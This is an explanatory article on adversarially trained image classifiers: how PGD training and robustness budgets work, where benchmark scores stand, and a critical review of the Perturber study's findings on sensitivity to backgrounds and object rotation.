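# Adversarially trained image classifiers and their weakness to scene changes

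## What is an adversarially trained image classifier, and what is it trained to withstand?

An image classifier is a program that names what is in a picture. Adversarial training trains it to give the same answer when someone slightly alters the pixels to make it fail. It is the most studied defence against such tampering, and the trained network resists many of the changes its training covered. This resistance does not reliably extend to other changes. In 2021, Sietzen and colleagues let experts alter a 3D scene shown to an adversarially trained network, and its output changed a great deal when they changed the background or rotated an object.

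Many of the classifiers in this literature are convolutional neural networks (CNNs). A CNN slides small grids of learned weights, called filters, across the image. Filters in the first layers respond to local patterns such as edges, and later layers combine those responses into larger patterns. The last layer produces a raw score, called a logit, for each class. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one, and the network predicts the class with the highest logit. Training adjusts the weights, often tens of millions of them, to reduce the loss, a number that is large when the network gives the correct class a low probability.

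Researchers often use two collections of labelled images, ImageNet and CIFAR-10. ImageNet has over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, such as golden retrievers and container ships, and networks usually receive them as crops of 224 by 224 pixels. CIFAR-10 has ten classes and images of only 32 by 32 pixels, so trying out ideas on it takes less computation.

### Adversarial examples and budgets

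An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly and deliberately so that a classifier gets it wrong. "Slightly" needs a number before anyone can train against it or test for it. The usual approach is to treat the image as a long list of values between 0 and 1 (three per pixel, for red, green and blue), to write the change as a second list δ of the same length, and to cap the size of δ at a budget ε. Two measures of size are common:

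- The ℓ∞ size is the largest single change in the list. A budget of 8/255 lets every value move by up to 8 of the 255 steps between black and full brightness, about 3% of the range.
- The ℓ2 size is the ordinary Euclidean length: square every change, add up the squares, take the root. An attacker can spend an ℓ2 budget on a large change to a few values or a tiny change to all of them.

The threat model is the set of changes that the attacker may use, and a claim of robustness means little without one. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, the paper that gave adversarial training its present form, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) wanted a set that captures which images look alike to people. They used the ℓ∞ budget, a convenient but rough stand-in for human perception, and left better notions of similarity to future research.

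A standard model, trained only on unperturbed images, has almost no defense against attacks within these small budgets. In the late-2020 standings of RobustBench's public leaderboard, *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness*, a standard network classified 94.78% of unperturbed CIFAR-10 test images correctly, but 0.00% under attack at ℓ∞ 8/255.

### The training objective

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the loss L small on average over images x and their labels y. Mądry and colleagues put an attacker inside that average:

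min over θ of E [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here S is the set of allowed perturbations and E is the average over the data. The inner "max" is the attack, which finds the allowed change to an image that most increases the loss for the current weights. The outer "min" is the training, which chooses weights that keep this worst-case loss low on average. If the inner maximum were small for an image, no allowed change could fool the network on it, whatever method the attacker used. Nobody can compute that maximum exactly for a network of useful size, so training relies on an approximation.

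That approximation is usually projected gradient descent (PGD), though here it moves up the gradient because the attacker wants a higher loss. For one training image, it works as follows.

1. Add a random perturbation that lies within the budget.
2. Run the network on the result and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to each pixel value, which gives the direction and the steepness of the change in loss as that value rises.
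3. Move the values a short step in the direction that raises the loss. In the ℓ∞ version only the sign of the gradient counts, so every value goes up or down by the same step α.
4. Project: if the image has left the permitted set, replace it with the nearest image inside the set.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times, then update the weights on the final image, paired with the original, correct label.

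Steps 2 to 4 fit in one line, with Π for the projection:

x(t+1) = Π [ x(t) + α · sign( ∇ L(θ, x(t), y) ) ]

Under an ℓ∞ budget, the projection clips each value separately to within ε of its original. Mądry and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 networks with seven steps of size 2 and a budget of 8, counted in brightness levels out of 255. A value of 120 can therefore range from 112 to 128. If the random start puts it at 123 and the gradient stays positive, it moves to 125, then 127, then 129, and the projection pulls it back to 128, where it stays unless the gradient changes sign. Without the projection, seven steps of 2 could move it 14 levels. An ℓ2 budget limits the length of the whole perturbation δ. If that length exceeds ε, the projection multiplies δ by ε divided by the length, which shortens the perturbation and keeps its direction.

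Each step requires a pass forwards and backwards through the network, so seven-step training takes roughly eight times the computation of ordinary training. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) needs less computation because it moves every value by the full ε in one step. Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained on FGSM examples with larger ε fitted those examples but had no robustness to PGD.

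The evidence that PGD comes near the true worst case is experimental. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. It ended at many different perturbations, but their losses were nearly the same, with no extreme outliers. They concluded that attacks using only gradients are unlikely to find much worse perturbations, though isolated ones could still exist. The outer half of the problem also relies on experimental evidence. A classical theorem justifies updating the weights at the worst perturbation, but its conditions do not strictly hold for these networks. In practice, the training loss still falls steadily.

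### The cost in clean accuracy

Adversarially trained networks make more mistakes on ordinary images than networks given standard training. In experiments by Mądry and colleagues, a wide CIFAR-10 network's clean accuracy (accuracy on unperturbed test images) was 95.2% after standard training and 87.3% after adversarial training.

Larger budgets reduce clean accuracy more. In *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) trained the same architectures at a range of budgets. Their ResNet-50, a common 50-layer CNN, had 75.80% clean accuracy on ImageNet with standard training. With adversarial training, it had 75.76% at an ℓ2 budget of 0.03, 70.43% at 1, 62.83% at 3, and 56.13% at 5.

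A toy problem from Tsipras and colleagues, which Tramèr and Boneh (2019) build on in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, shows how such a cost can arise even with perfect training. The label is +1 or −1. One strong feature, also +1 or −1, matches the label most of the time, say 90%. Thousands of weak features are each mostly noise, but their averages are shifted very slightly towards the label. With 10,000 weak features, an average shift of 0.03 and noise of standard deviation 1, their sum gives the right label about 99.9% of the time. But an attacker who can change each feature by 0.06 can reverse all of these shifts, making the sum wrong about 99.9% of the time. A change of 0.06 cannot turn the strong feature from +1 to −1, so a classifier that must withstand the attack has to rely on that feature and accept 90% accuracy. Tramèr and Boneh warn that such distributions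 are much simpler than real images and do not necessarily show that the cost is inevitable for them. Still, the example offers a plausible partial explanation, which is that standard models get some of their accuracy from information that a small perturbation can overwrite.

A less accurate classifier can still learn features that work better for another task. When Salman and colleagues froze their ImageNet networks and trained only a new last layer on CIFAR-10, the best adversarially trained network reached 95.50% accuracy and the best standard one reached 81.29%.

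*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) is the most systematic measurement of how much adversarial training reduces accuracy on clean images. It compared nearly all of the 186 adversarially trained models on RobustBench with a standard model of the same or a related architecture. The average loss was 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 at ℓ∞ 8/255, 8.5 points on ImageNet at ℓ∞ 4/255, and 17.5 points on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. Most of the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 comparisons use a related architecture. The ImageNet comparisons all use the same architecture, but many of the standard models were trained with older recipes, so the gap to a standard model with an up-to-date recipe is probably larger.

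### Where robust accuracy stands

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a network still classifies correctly under attack within a stated threat model. RobustBench measures it with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, some of which use the network's gradients while others only query its outputs. In July 2026, the leading models in Bunzel's count stood as follows.

| Test images | Threat model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
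|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 0.5 | 95.51% | 87.28% |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% |

The best robust accuracy on the first row was 65.87% in late 2020, so there has been progress, but about a quarter of small, easy-looking images are still misclassified under an attack that changes no pixel value by more than 3%. The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024, and there may be better results elsewhere. A second set of ImageNet measurements agrees closely with the leaderboard. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) reports 79.7% clean and 62.3% robust accuracy for a large network with a newer, non-convolutional design, and 71.0% and 42.2% for an adversarially trained ResNet-101. These figures come from a sample of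 1,000 images, so differences of about one percentage point are not meaningful.

### What a robustness score covers

A robust accuracy figure is an upper limit, because it counts the images on which the tested attacks failed, and a better attack can only lower it. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network scored 56.1% against single-step FGSM, 50.0% against seven steps of PGD and 45.8% against twenty, with the same weights and perturbation budget. Some published defences did far worse when outsiders tested them. Four on the late-2020 RobustBench leaderboard kept less than 2% of their accuracy under AutoAttack, including one with 91.03% clean accuracy and 0.00% robust accuracy. In the *RobustBench* paper, the leaderboard's team also noted the risk that new defences would become tuned to AutoAttack itself, and invited outside evaluations with attacks adapted to each model.

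Training against several attacks does not guarantee that a classifier will resist them. Tramèr and Boneh trained a network on handwritten digits against three kinds of perturbation at once. Part of its apparent resistance to all three arose because the training had made its gradients uninformative, which hindered gradient-based attacks. Attacks that didn't use gradients reduced its accuracy to 52%.

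*Robust Image Classifiers Fail under Shifted Adversarial Perturbations* (Amerehi and Healy, 2025), from the University of Limerick, makes the same point about models with good AutoAttack scores. Amerehi and Healy took the perturbation produced by FGSM, a weak single-step attack, and slightly transformed it before adding it to the image. Models that held up well against plain FGSM were vulnerable to this variant. Amerehi and Healy take this to mean that current defences may generalise poorly beyond the threat models they assume, and that narrow tests can inflate their scores. How worrying this is depends on whether the altered perturbation still fits the budget. If so, AutoAttack missed failures it was supposed to find. Otherwise, the models failed against something they weren't trained to withstand.

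A high score also doesn't mean that a network classifies images as people do. Reznik and colleagues generated 1,008 images to which pairs of robust ImageNet classifiers assigned different labels, and asked 60 participants to choose between the two labels. The four classifiers used to generate the images matched individual participants about half the time, but an average near 50% was inevitable because each choice could match only one classifier in a pair. A comparison with 17 other robust models, which weren't used to generate the images, is more informative. Their labels matched participants' choices 67.3% of the time, while participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time.

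### Why a scene change lies outside the threat model

All the budgets so far describe changes that a person would barely notice. A scene change, meaning a change to what is in front of the camera or to the camera itself, is much larger. An ImageNet crop has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values. Suppose a new background alters half of them by 0.2 each, a modest difference such as mid-grey to a lighter grey. The ℓ2 distance between the old and new images is then √(75,264 × 0.04), or about 55. A typical training budget is 3, the value Salman and colleagues chose for their highly robust models, so the new image is about 18 times further from the original than any attack used in training. The ℓ∞ distance is 0.2, roughly 13 times the usual ImageNet budget of 4/255 (about 0.016).

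Within a distance limit of 3, only 225 values can change by 0.2 each. That is 75 pixels, a patch of less than nine by nine in an image of more than 50,000 pixels. Even a small camera movement can exceed this limit. If the camera shifts so that one vertical edge with a contrast of 0.5 moves sideways by a single pixel over the full height of the image, 672 values change by 0.5 and the distance is about 13.

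So the training objective contains no term for a new background or a turned object, and a low adversarial loss doesn't guarantee that the classifier can handle either. Researchers tend to treat perturbations and shifts in the kind of data as separate problems. For example, Robey's 2024 thesis, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, covers them in separate parts, with different algorithms for each.

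These distances don't show that the network will fail, because pixel distance is a poor guide to difficulty. Brightening every value by 0.1 moves an image a distance of about 39, yet hardly anyone would find the result hard to recognise. A standard model has no guarantee for scene changes either. Only experiments can show whether adversarial training happens to help with them, makes no difference, or does harm. Tramèr and Boneh note that defences against one type of perturbation have sometimes increased vulnerability to others.

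## What did experts find when they changed a 3D scene in front of such a network?

*Interactive Analysis of CNN Robustness* (Sietzen, Lechner and colleagues, 2021) presented Perturber, a web page for testing how image classifiers respond to scene changes. Users alter a 3D scene with sliders and watch the live output of one or two classifiers.

They built the tool because the usual method is slow. A researcher normally alters a batch of images with a script, logs the predictions and compares the networks afterwards. The machine learning experts who advised on the tool said such an experiment takes several hours to set up, which makes it hard to test a hunch.

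### The scene and the sliders

The scene shows a dog or a vehicle, and users can also upload 3D models of their own. The dog was a deliberate choice. Sietzen and colleagues count 90 dog breeds among ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so a network trained on ImageNet has many neurons (individual learned pattern detectors) that respond to snouts, fur or ears. The vehicle is there because it looks nothing like a dog. More than 20 factors are adjustable, alone or in any combination:

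| Kind of change | What the user can do |
|---|---|
| Geometry | Move the camera around the object, zoom, shift the view sideways, tilt the image |
| Scene | Swap, blur or desaturate the background; change the lighting; blur or remove the object's texture |
| Shape | Morph a dog into a cat, or a fire engine into a race car, with shape and texture on separate sliders |
| Colour | Shift the hue, reduce the saturation, darken the image, change the contrast |
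| Frequency | Suppress fine detail or coarse structure |
| Spatial | Cut the image into a grid and shuffle the pieces |
| Adversarial | Run a PGD attack on the current image |

The attack is the only change too slow to control with a live slider. Instead, each button press performs one PGD step of length ε/8, so the perturbation needs at least eight presses to reach its maximum size, ε. The first step takes about ten seconds on a powerful PC. Once the perturbation is finished, the user can fade it in and out over the scene and see how the predictions change.

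The tool runs entirely on the user's own graphics processor. Sietzen (2022), in *Visual Analytics for Convolutional Neural Network Robustness*, reports 5 images per second on a 2018 MacBook Pro displaying the predictions of two networks, and more than 40 on a gaming notebook displaying only the neurons of one network.

The display lists each network's five highest-scoring classes, as logits or probabilities. It also shows selected neurons, each with a map of where it responds in the current image and a feature visualization, which is a synthetic picture of the pattern that excites it most. For example, two neurons in a middle layer of the standard model respond to patterns at particular angles, and their activations change strongly when the user turns a textured race car. So even ordinary training produces neurons sensitive to an object's orientation. Robustness depends on how much of that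 sensitivity reaches the final prediction.

### Why the scene is synthetic

Photographs make it hard to tell which factor caused a mistake. Suppose a network recognises dogs on lawns more often than dogs in streets. The street photographs probably also differ in lighting, distance, pose and breed, and any of these could explain the gap. A rendering program computes an image from separate settings for the object, its surface texture, the lights, the background and the camera. A user can therefore replace the lawn with a street without changing any other setting. If the prediction changes, the background caused it. The user can then turn the dog as well, to see whether the two changes together cause more mistakes than either alone.

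Some sliders change more than one thing at once. Zooming out makes the object smaller and gives the background a larger share of the image, so a network that fails after a zoom may be failing because of size, background or both. Similarly, turning a dog hides one side of its face and reveals another.

A network may also respond differently to a computer-generated dog than to a photograph of a real one. Sietzen and colleagues argue that responses to rendered scenes are still informative about responses to real ones. They cite Aubry and Russell (2015), who found that CNNs respond consistently to simple rendered models and natural images, and Gaidon and colleagues (2016), who found only a small gap between virtual and real scenes for high-level vision algorithms. But both studies predate the adversarial training method of Mądry and colleagues. An adversarially trained model may treat renderings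 differently from photographs even if a standard model does not, and in that case some of the odd behaviour in Perturber would come from the rendering.

### Three versions of one network

All the networks in Perturber are versions of Inception-V1, a CNN also known as GoogLeNet. An earlier project, Circuits, had already sorted many of its neurons into families by what they respond to, and Perturber offers those families in its menus. Users can choose between:

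- the standard model, trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs;
- an adversarially trained version, which Sietzen and colleagues made by training the standard model further on PGD examples for about 50,000 iterations;
- a version they trained further for about 90,000 iterations on Stylized-ImageNet, a copy of ImageNet repainted in various artistic styles to make networks rely less on texture and more on shape.

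Both modified versions were fine-tuned from the standard model, meaning that training started from its finished weights. Sietzen and colleagues did this so that users could compare neurons. Two networks that start from different random weights may both learn to detect dog snouts, but not necessarily with the same neuron. Neuron 222 in a given layer could respond to snouts in one network and to car windows in the other, which would make a side-by-side display meaningless. With a shared starting point, neuron 222 initially responds to the same features in both networks, and fine-tuning adjusts it from there.

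This makes the match plausible but doesn't guarantee it. Sietzen and colleagues left every layer free to change, and their feature visualizations of neuron 222 differ noticeably between the three versions. They also saved 17 intermediate versions from the adversarial fine-tuning and seven from the other fine-tuning, so a user can follow how a neuron changed.

Each iteration used 128 images, so 50,000 iterations covered 6.4 million images, or about five passes through ImageNet. Training stopped at a top-5 error of around 0.5, meaning the network's five best guesses missed the correct class for about half of the training images. For the adversarially trained network, this figure presumably refers to images under attack, which are harder to classify than ordinary ones. Even so, that network was probably a weaker classifier overall than the standard model next to it. Any difference between the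 two on screen could come from the effect of adversarial training on the network's features, or from a less accurate network being easier to push from one answer to another.

### What the five researchers noticed

Sietzen and colleagues asked five machine learning researchers (four PhD students and a postdoc) to explore the tool. Four did so in individual video calls of about an hour. The fifth preferred to work alone and sent a written report. In each call, the participant described their research, watched a short demonstration, said what they hoped to learn, and then experimented freely while thinking aloud. Before each action, they were supposed to say what they intended and what they expected the network to do. Sietzen and the paper's last author watched the shared screen and helped when someone couldn't find a function.

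The five experts mostly looked for failures, and one described the aim as "How can I break a model?" Three were surprised by how vulnerable the adversarially trained model seemed to geometric changes such as zooming or rotating. Two found it highly sensitive to background changes. One expert disturbed the model by combining both kinds of change, tilting the dog and placing it in front of a street.

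The published example of background sensitivity uses the race car. Blurring the background had little effect on the standard model's predictions. The adversarially trained model, however, gave "racer", ImageNet's name for a race car, a probability of 11% when the background was grass and 7% when the same car was shown against a uniform green.

Sietzen and colleagues call this model "very sensitive" to the background, which is a strong description of a drop of four percentage points, although the probability did fall by more than a third. The same proportional cut in the odds would take a network from 90% to about 85%, which few people would find notable. The low starting probability seems at least as important as the model's sensitivity. With only 11% on the correct class, many other classes have similar probabilities, and a small disturbance can change which one ranks first.

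The example also doesn't show why the probability fell. The network may have learned to treat certain backgrounds as evidence for a race car, or an unnaturally smooth green area may disrupt its predictions whatever the object is. Distinguishing between these explanations requires tests with many objects and backgrounds.

In Perturber, the adversarially trained model also resisted adversarial attacks better than the standard model, as intended. An attack meant to make a network classify the fire engine scene as "badger" reduced the probability of "fire engine" to 0.1% in the standard model and 6% in the adversarially trained one. As the attack grew stronger, some neurons associated with cats became more active in the standard model, while their counterparts in the adversarially trained model hardly reacted. The participant who tried this concluded that adversarial attacks affect only the standard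 model.

That conclusion is too strong. A probability of 6% is sixty times as high as 0.1%, but it is still low, and it had fallen from a higher value. The set-up also computes the attack from one network, chosen by the user, and applies the perturbation to the scene that both networks receive. An attack computed from the standard model would be an easy test for the other network. A fair comparison would attack each network separately, as RobustBench does to measure robust accuracy.

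One participant showed that the standard model also failed, sometimes changing its prediction rapidly while the dog merely slid across the image. Another expected the Stylized-ImageNet version to handle blur noticeably worse than the standard model, but it did not on the scene he tried. Participants found the feature visualizations of the adversarially trained model more "intuitive" or "cartoonish" than those of the standard model, though they mostly watched the predictions and paid less attention to individual neurons.

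The tool also led to the idea of copying the early layers of an adversarially trained network into a new one, freezing them, and training the remaining layers in the standard way. Sietzen reports that in a test on a ResNet-18, a small CNN, this increased robustness to adversarial examples with a negligible loss of accuracy. If the result holds more widely, much of the resistance to pixel attacks must come from the early layers.

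### How far the sessions can be trusted

The study had only five participants, and three of them are co-authors of the paper. Two of these had helped to design Perturber, and the third was new to the tool at the session but joined the design work afterwards. The remaining two participants appear to be Robert Geirhos, the first author of the Stylized-ImageNet paper, and Roland Zimmermann, since the acknowledgements thank both for taking part. Three participants were surprised by zooming or rotating, so at least one of them must have been a co-author. Sietzen and colleagues disclose these roles and point out that such co-authorship is common in studies that design a tool together with its users.

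How participants searched matters more than who they were. Someone trying to break a network will keep moving sliders until it fails, so the resulting failures are weak evidence of how often it fails on ordinary images. Rotation, zoom, sideways movement and background changes were among the changes participants made most often, so it isn't surprising that the most notable failures turned up there. The absence of such failures elsewhere is no evidence that the network copes well with, say, new lighting. Everyone also examined the same adversarially trained network, from one training run, with a handful of 3D objects. If three people noticed the same weakness in it, that counts as only one observation about adversarial training.

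However, the participants were specialists in the interpretability and robustness of neural networks. They had not come to confirm a known result, and what they saw surprised them. The side-by-side display gave them a rough control, because the standard model received the same image at the same moment. The tool could also show users that they were wrong, as it did for the participant whose prediction about blur was incorrect.

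The sessions were therefore useful for forming hypotheses but poorly suited to testing them. Participants agreed, and valued being able to form an idea quickly and leave the formal test to a more controlled setting. As Sietzen later stated them, the two main hypotheses were that adversarially trained classifiers depend more on backgrounds for their predictions and are more sensitive to rotation of the main object about its vertical axis (yaw).

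Both hypotheses go beyond what was observed. The participants saw one network react to new backgrounds, but the first hypothesis is that a whole class of networks relies on the background to classify images. The second is narrower in one respect, because it covers only yaw, while the geometric changes also included zooming and tilting. Sietzen and colleagues then measured both effects on a different architecture, using natural photographs for the backgrounds and new renderings for the rotations.

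## Did the findings hold for another architecture and other images?

The background finding held on a new architecture and on photographs. The rotation finding also held on the new architecture, but the evidence is weaker because it covers only computer-generated objects and uses a measure that doesn't count mistakes.

### The two networks

Both tests compare two versions of ResNet-50, the 50-layer CNN that Salman and colleagues also used. Sietzen and colleagues took the standard version from torchvision, a widely used library of ready-made networks, and the adversarially trained version from *robustness*, a code library that Engstrom, Ilyas and three others released in 2019. Using other people's networks removes one doubt about the Perturber sessions, which relied on a single network that Sietzen and colleagues had fine-tuned themselves.

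The paper gives the training budget as an ℓ2 size of 3/255, which is almost certainly a slip for 3. With a budget of 3/255, an attacker could change only nine of an image's 150,528 values by one brightness level each. A budget of 3 could change every value by about two levels. It is also the typical ℓ2 budget for ImageNet networks, and *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (2022) lists it for five architectures. Researchers normally write ℓ∞ budgets in 255ths, which is probably where the stray denominator came from.

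The difference greatly affects the comparison. Salman and colleagues' ResNet-50 lost almost no clean accuracy at a budget of 0.03, more than twice 3/255. A network trained at 3/255 would therefore probably behave almost exactly like a standard one, and a gap between the two would be weak evidence about adversarial training.

If the budget was 3, the comparison is meaningful, but the two networks differ in their accuracy on clean images. Sietzen and colleagues don't report clean accuracies, but adversarial training at this budget lowered the clean accuracy of Salman and colleagues' ResNet-50 by about 13 percentage points.

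### Backgrounds chosen to mislead

In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) cut objects out of ImageNet photographs and pasted them onto backgrounds from other photographs. They sorted the objects into nine broad classes, such as dog, vehicle and fish, and called the collection ImageNet-9. They also published a test based on it, the Backgrounds Challenge, which uses adversarial backgrounds. These are backgrounds chosen because they mislead the classifier, whereas adversarial training uses small, computed perturbations of the pixels.

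On this challenge, the standard ResNet-50 scored 22.3% and the adversarially trained one 12.3%. Sietzen and colleagues say that random guessing would give 11.1%, or one in nine, and conclude that the adversarially trained network is considerably more susceptible to such backgrounds. Whether 12.3% amounts to almost complete failure depends on how the challenge awards points.

Sietzen and colleagues don't explain the scoring, but other published results narrow down the possibilities. If the challenge showed each object on one new background and counted correct answers, a standard ResNet-50 should do well. Xiao and colleagues report that it classifies 76.3% of objects correctly on backgrounds from randomly chosen classes. Lowering that to 22.3% requires searching for the most damaging backgrounds.

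*Noise or Signal* describes such a search. Xiao and colleagues tried many backgrounds with each object and counted the object as vulnerable if any of them made the classifier name the background's class. The most effective insect background fooled their network on 52% of the objects that weren't insects. When they could pick any insect background for each object, the share rose to 66.55%. With backgrounds from all classes, 87.5% of objects were vulnerable. *Re-labeling ImageNet* (2021), which reports more scores on the challenge, also describes it as selecting backgrounds adversarially.

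The most likely rule is therefore that a network earns a point for an object only if it classifies the object correctly against every available background. Under that rule, scores can fall below 11.1%. Guessing independently for each image gives a one in nine chance of earning the point with one background, one in 81 with two, and practically none with a few hundred. The only uninformed strategy that reaches 11.1% is to give the same answer every time. A classifier that looked only at the background would score zero, because it would misclassify the object against any background from a wrong class. That score is the more useful comparison for a hypothesis about reliance on backgrounds.

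On this reading, the adversarially trained network withstood every background for about one object in eight, while the standard network did so for between one in five and one in four. The difference is clear, but smaller than the difference between a working classifier and one that guesses.

Xiao and colleagues give 11.11% as the accuracy of random guessing on ordinary test sets, in which each image counts separately. A network can score lower even on those sets. ImageNet networks choose among 1,000 classes, of which only 370 belong to the nine groups. If any answer outside those 370 counts as wrong, uniformly random guessing would be correct about 4% of the time. In *Characterizing and Improving the Robustness of Self-Supervised Learning through Background Augmentations* (2021), several networks scored between 3.6% and 6.1% on images with a black box in place of the object.

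Alternatively, the challenge may use a fixed set of hard images, selected in advance with a reference network and scored individually. In that case, 11.1% would be a more reasonable baseline. The adversarially trained network's low score would also be more surprising, since backgrounds selected against a standard network should most reduce the accuracy of other standard networks.

### How much a ten-point gap means

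Counting an object as correct only if the network recognises it on every background magnifies small differences in accuracy. Suppose each object appears on ten backgrounds, and each background has the same, independent chance of causing an error. A network that classifies 86% of individual images correctly would get all ten right for 22% of the objects, while one that classifies 81% correctly would do so for only 12%. A five-point difference in accuracy on individual images can therefore cut the score by nearly half. These percentages are only illustrative, because some objects are hard to recognise anywhere and so errors on different backgrounds aren't independent.

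Luck in the choice of test images is unlikely to explain the gap. ImageNet-9 has 4,050 test images, and if the challenge includes about as many objects, sampling error in the gap would be around one percentage point. Differences in training are a more serious concern, since Sietzen and colleagues tested only one network of each kind. The standard ResNet-50 in *Re-labeling ImageNet* scored 25.9% on the same challenge, 3.6 points above the one from torchvision. The score rose to 34.6% with labels that describe each region of a training image separately, and to 36.0% with mixed images and extra training data as well. None of these networks were adversarially trained, yet their scores differed by as much as the gap that Sietzen and colleagues found.

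The adversarially trained network's lower clean accuracy could contribute to the gap in two ways. One is that it may misclassify more objects even before anyone changes the background, but this can't account for the whole gap. Xiao and colleagues' standard ResNet-50 classified 96.2% of the original ImageNet-9 photographs correctly. If the torchvision network did equally well, it stayed correct on every background for about 23% of the objects it initially recognised. The adversarially trained network would match that rate only if it recognised just 53% of the original photographs. That is implausibly low, because Salman and colleagues' comparable network reached 62.83% on the much harder task of choosing among all 1,000 classes, where, unlike in ImageNet-9, mistaking one breed of dog for another counts as an error.

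It is harder to exclude the other possibility, that a small disturbance may be enough to change a less certain network's answer, as with the race car in Perturber. Standard networks show how large such effects could be. In tests by Xiao and colleagues, a small version of MobileNet, an architecture designed for phones, had 67.9% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 77.6% for ResNet-50. The difference was twice as large on random backgrounds, where MobileNet had 56.1% accuracy and ResNet-50 had 76.3%. But ImageNet accuracy doesn't fully explain such differences. EfficientNet-B0 had almost the same ImageNet accuracy as ResNet-50, at 77.2%, but classified only 67.8% of objects correctly on random backgrounds.

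A better control would be a standard ResNet-50 with the same clean accuracy as the adversarially trained one, perhaps from stopping its training early or using fewer images. If that model also scored around 12%, the result would reflect weak classification in general. If it scored closer to 22%, adversarial training would be the more likely cause.

Cutting and pasting can also affect accuracy, because the cut-outs can have rough edges or keep traces of their old surroundings. Xiao and colleagues made the new backgrounds by taking a strip from beside the original object and repeating it across the image. Pasting an object onto another background from its own class lowered ResNet-50's accuracy from 96.2% to 82.3%, and using a background from a random class lowered it by only another 6 points. A single challenge score therefore can't show whether an adversarially trained network depends more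 on background content than a standard one or is just more sensitive to the editing.

The test is good evidence that this adversarially trained ResNet-50 is easier to mislead with pasted backgrounds, but it doesn't establish that the network gives the background more weight in ordinary photographs.

### Turning four objects

For the rotation test, Sietzen and colleagues rendered the four 3D models that Perturber supplies for morphing: a dog, a cat, a fire engine and a race car. They used seven yaw angles from −70° to 70°, about 23.3° apart, each at two pitch angles (which set how far the camera is above the object) and two distances. This gave 28 views of each object, or 112 images in all.

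For each combination of object, pitch and distance, the view at −23.3° served as the prototype, a reference for the other six. Some of those six are close to the prototype and others are far away: the view at 70° differs from it by more than a right angle. Sietzen and colleagues then calculated a fluctuation score, which measures how far a network's highest logits move as the object turns:

f = Σ over y of ‖ l\*₁₀ − l₁₀(y) ‖₂ / s(l\*)

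Here l\*₁₀ lists the ten highest logits in the prototype view, and l₁₀(y) lists the logits for the same ten classes at yaw angle y. The double bars stand for Euclidean distance. The divisor s(l\*) is the standard deviation of all 1,000 class logits in the prototype view. Dividing by it makes networks with different logit scales comparable, because doubling every logit doubles both the distance and the divisor.

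Suppose there are only three classes, and the score tracks the prototype's top two, dog and cat. The prototype's logits are 6, 3 and 0, with a standard deviation of 3 (dividing by n − 1).

| View | Dog | Cat | Car | Prediction | Distance moved by dog and cat | Added to score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype | 6 | 3 | 0 | Dog | – | – |
| Turned left | 3 | 7 | 0 | Cat | √(3² + 4²) = 5 | 1.67 |
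| Turned right | 10 | 6 | 0 | Dog | √(4² + 3²) = 5 | 1.67 |
| Turned further right | 6 | 3 | 8 | Car | 0 | 0 |

The fluctuation score is 3.33. Turning the dog left adds as much to the score as turning it right, although the left turn produces a mistake and the right turn raises the probability of "dog" from 95% to 98%. The last view also produces a mistake but adds nothing, because the score doesn't include "car". The same could happen in the real test if a class outside the prototype's top ten rose to first place.

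Raising all the logits by the same amount also increases the score, although it leaves every probability unchanged. Some change in the logits is also appropriate, because a dog may really look more like a different breed from the front than from the side.

### What the rotation scores support

The average fluctuation score was considerably higher for the adversarially trained network on three of the four objects. Sietzen and colleagues conclude that such a network "can be indeed more vulnerable to rotations of the main object". The word "can" makes this a modest claim, but "vulnerable" suggests mistakes, and they don't report how often either network was wrong. They also don't say whether both networks classified the prototypes correctly. If a network didn't, its fluctuation score measures movement away from a wrong answer.

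The divisor could also produce part of the difference. The top ten logits may move the same distance in two networks, but if the other 990 are closer together in one, that network will tend to have a smaller standard deviation and so a higher score. This may be a reasonable measure of instability, since a given movement matters more when the logits are close together. But without separate figures for the distance and the divisor, it's impossible to tell whether the adversarially trained network's logits moved more or merely had a narrower spread.

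Four objects are too few to support a general claim. If a coin toss decided which network fluctuated more on each object, the adversarially trained network would still fluctuate more on at least three of the four about 31% of the time. That calculation ignores the size of the differences, which Sietzen and colleagues call considerable, so it understates the evidence. They show standard deviations as error bars but report no significance test.

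The number of scores in each average is unclear. The method description gives 16 prototype views, four for each object, but the results description refers to an average over "all 28 prototype views". This is probably another slip, since 28 is the number of images per object, and each bar would then average four scores. If every view took a turn as the prototype, each bar would average 28. More scores from the same object wouldn't help much, because they come from overlapping sets of images.

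A more convincing version would use dozens of objects and, for each prototype a network recognised, count the turns at which the network no longer recognised the object. It would also include a standard network of similar clean accuracy, as the background test should have done.

### What each test repeated

Sietzen and colleagues ran two tests of whether the participants' observations held beyond Perturber's scene, synthetic images and Inception-V1. One test changed more of the original setup than the other.

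| | Perturber sessions | Background test | Rotation test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Inception-V1 | ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 |
| Images | Rendered scenes | Photographed objects on pasted backgrounds | Renderings of Perturber's own four models |
| Outcome | Changes in the live output | Share of objects classified correctly | Movement of the top ten logits |

The background test is the stronger replication. It shows that a second adversarially trained network has a similar weakness and that the effect is not limited to rendered scenes. But unlike the Perturber sessions, the test used backgrounds picked to suggest another class. A network might fail on those backgrounds yet cope well with plain or unusual ones.

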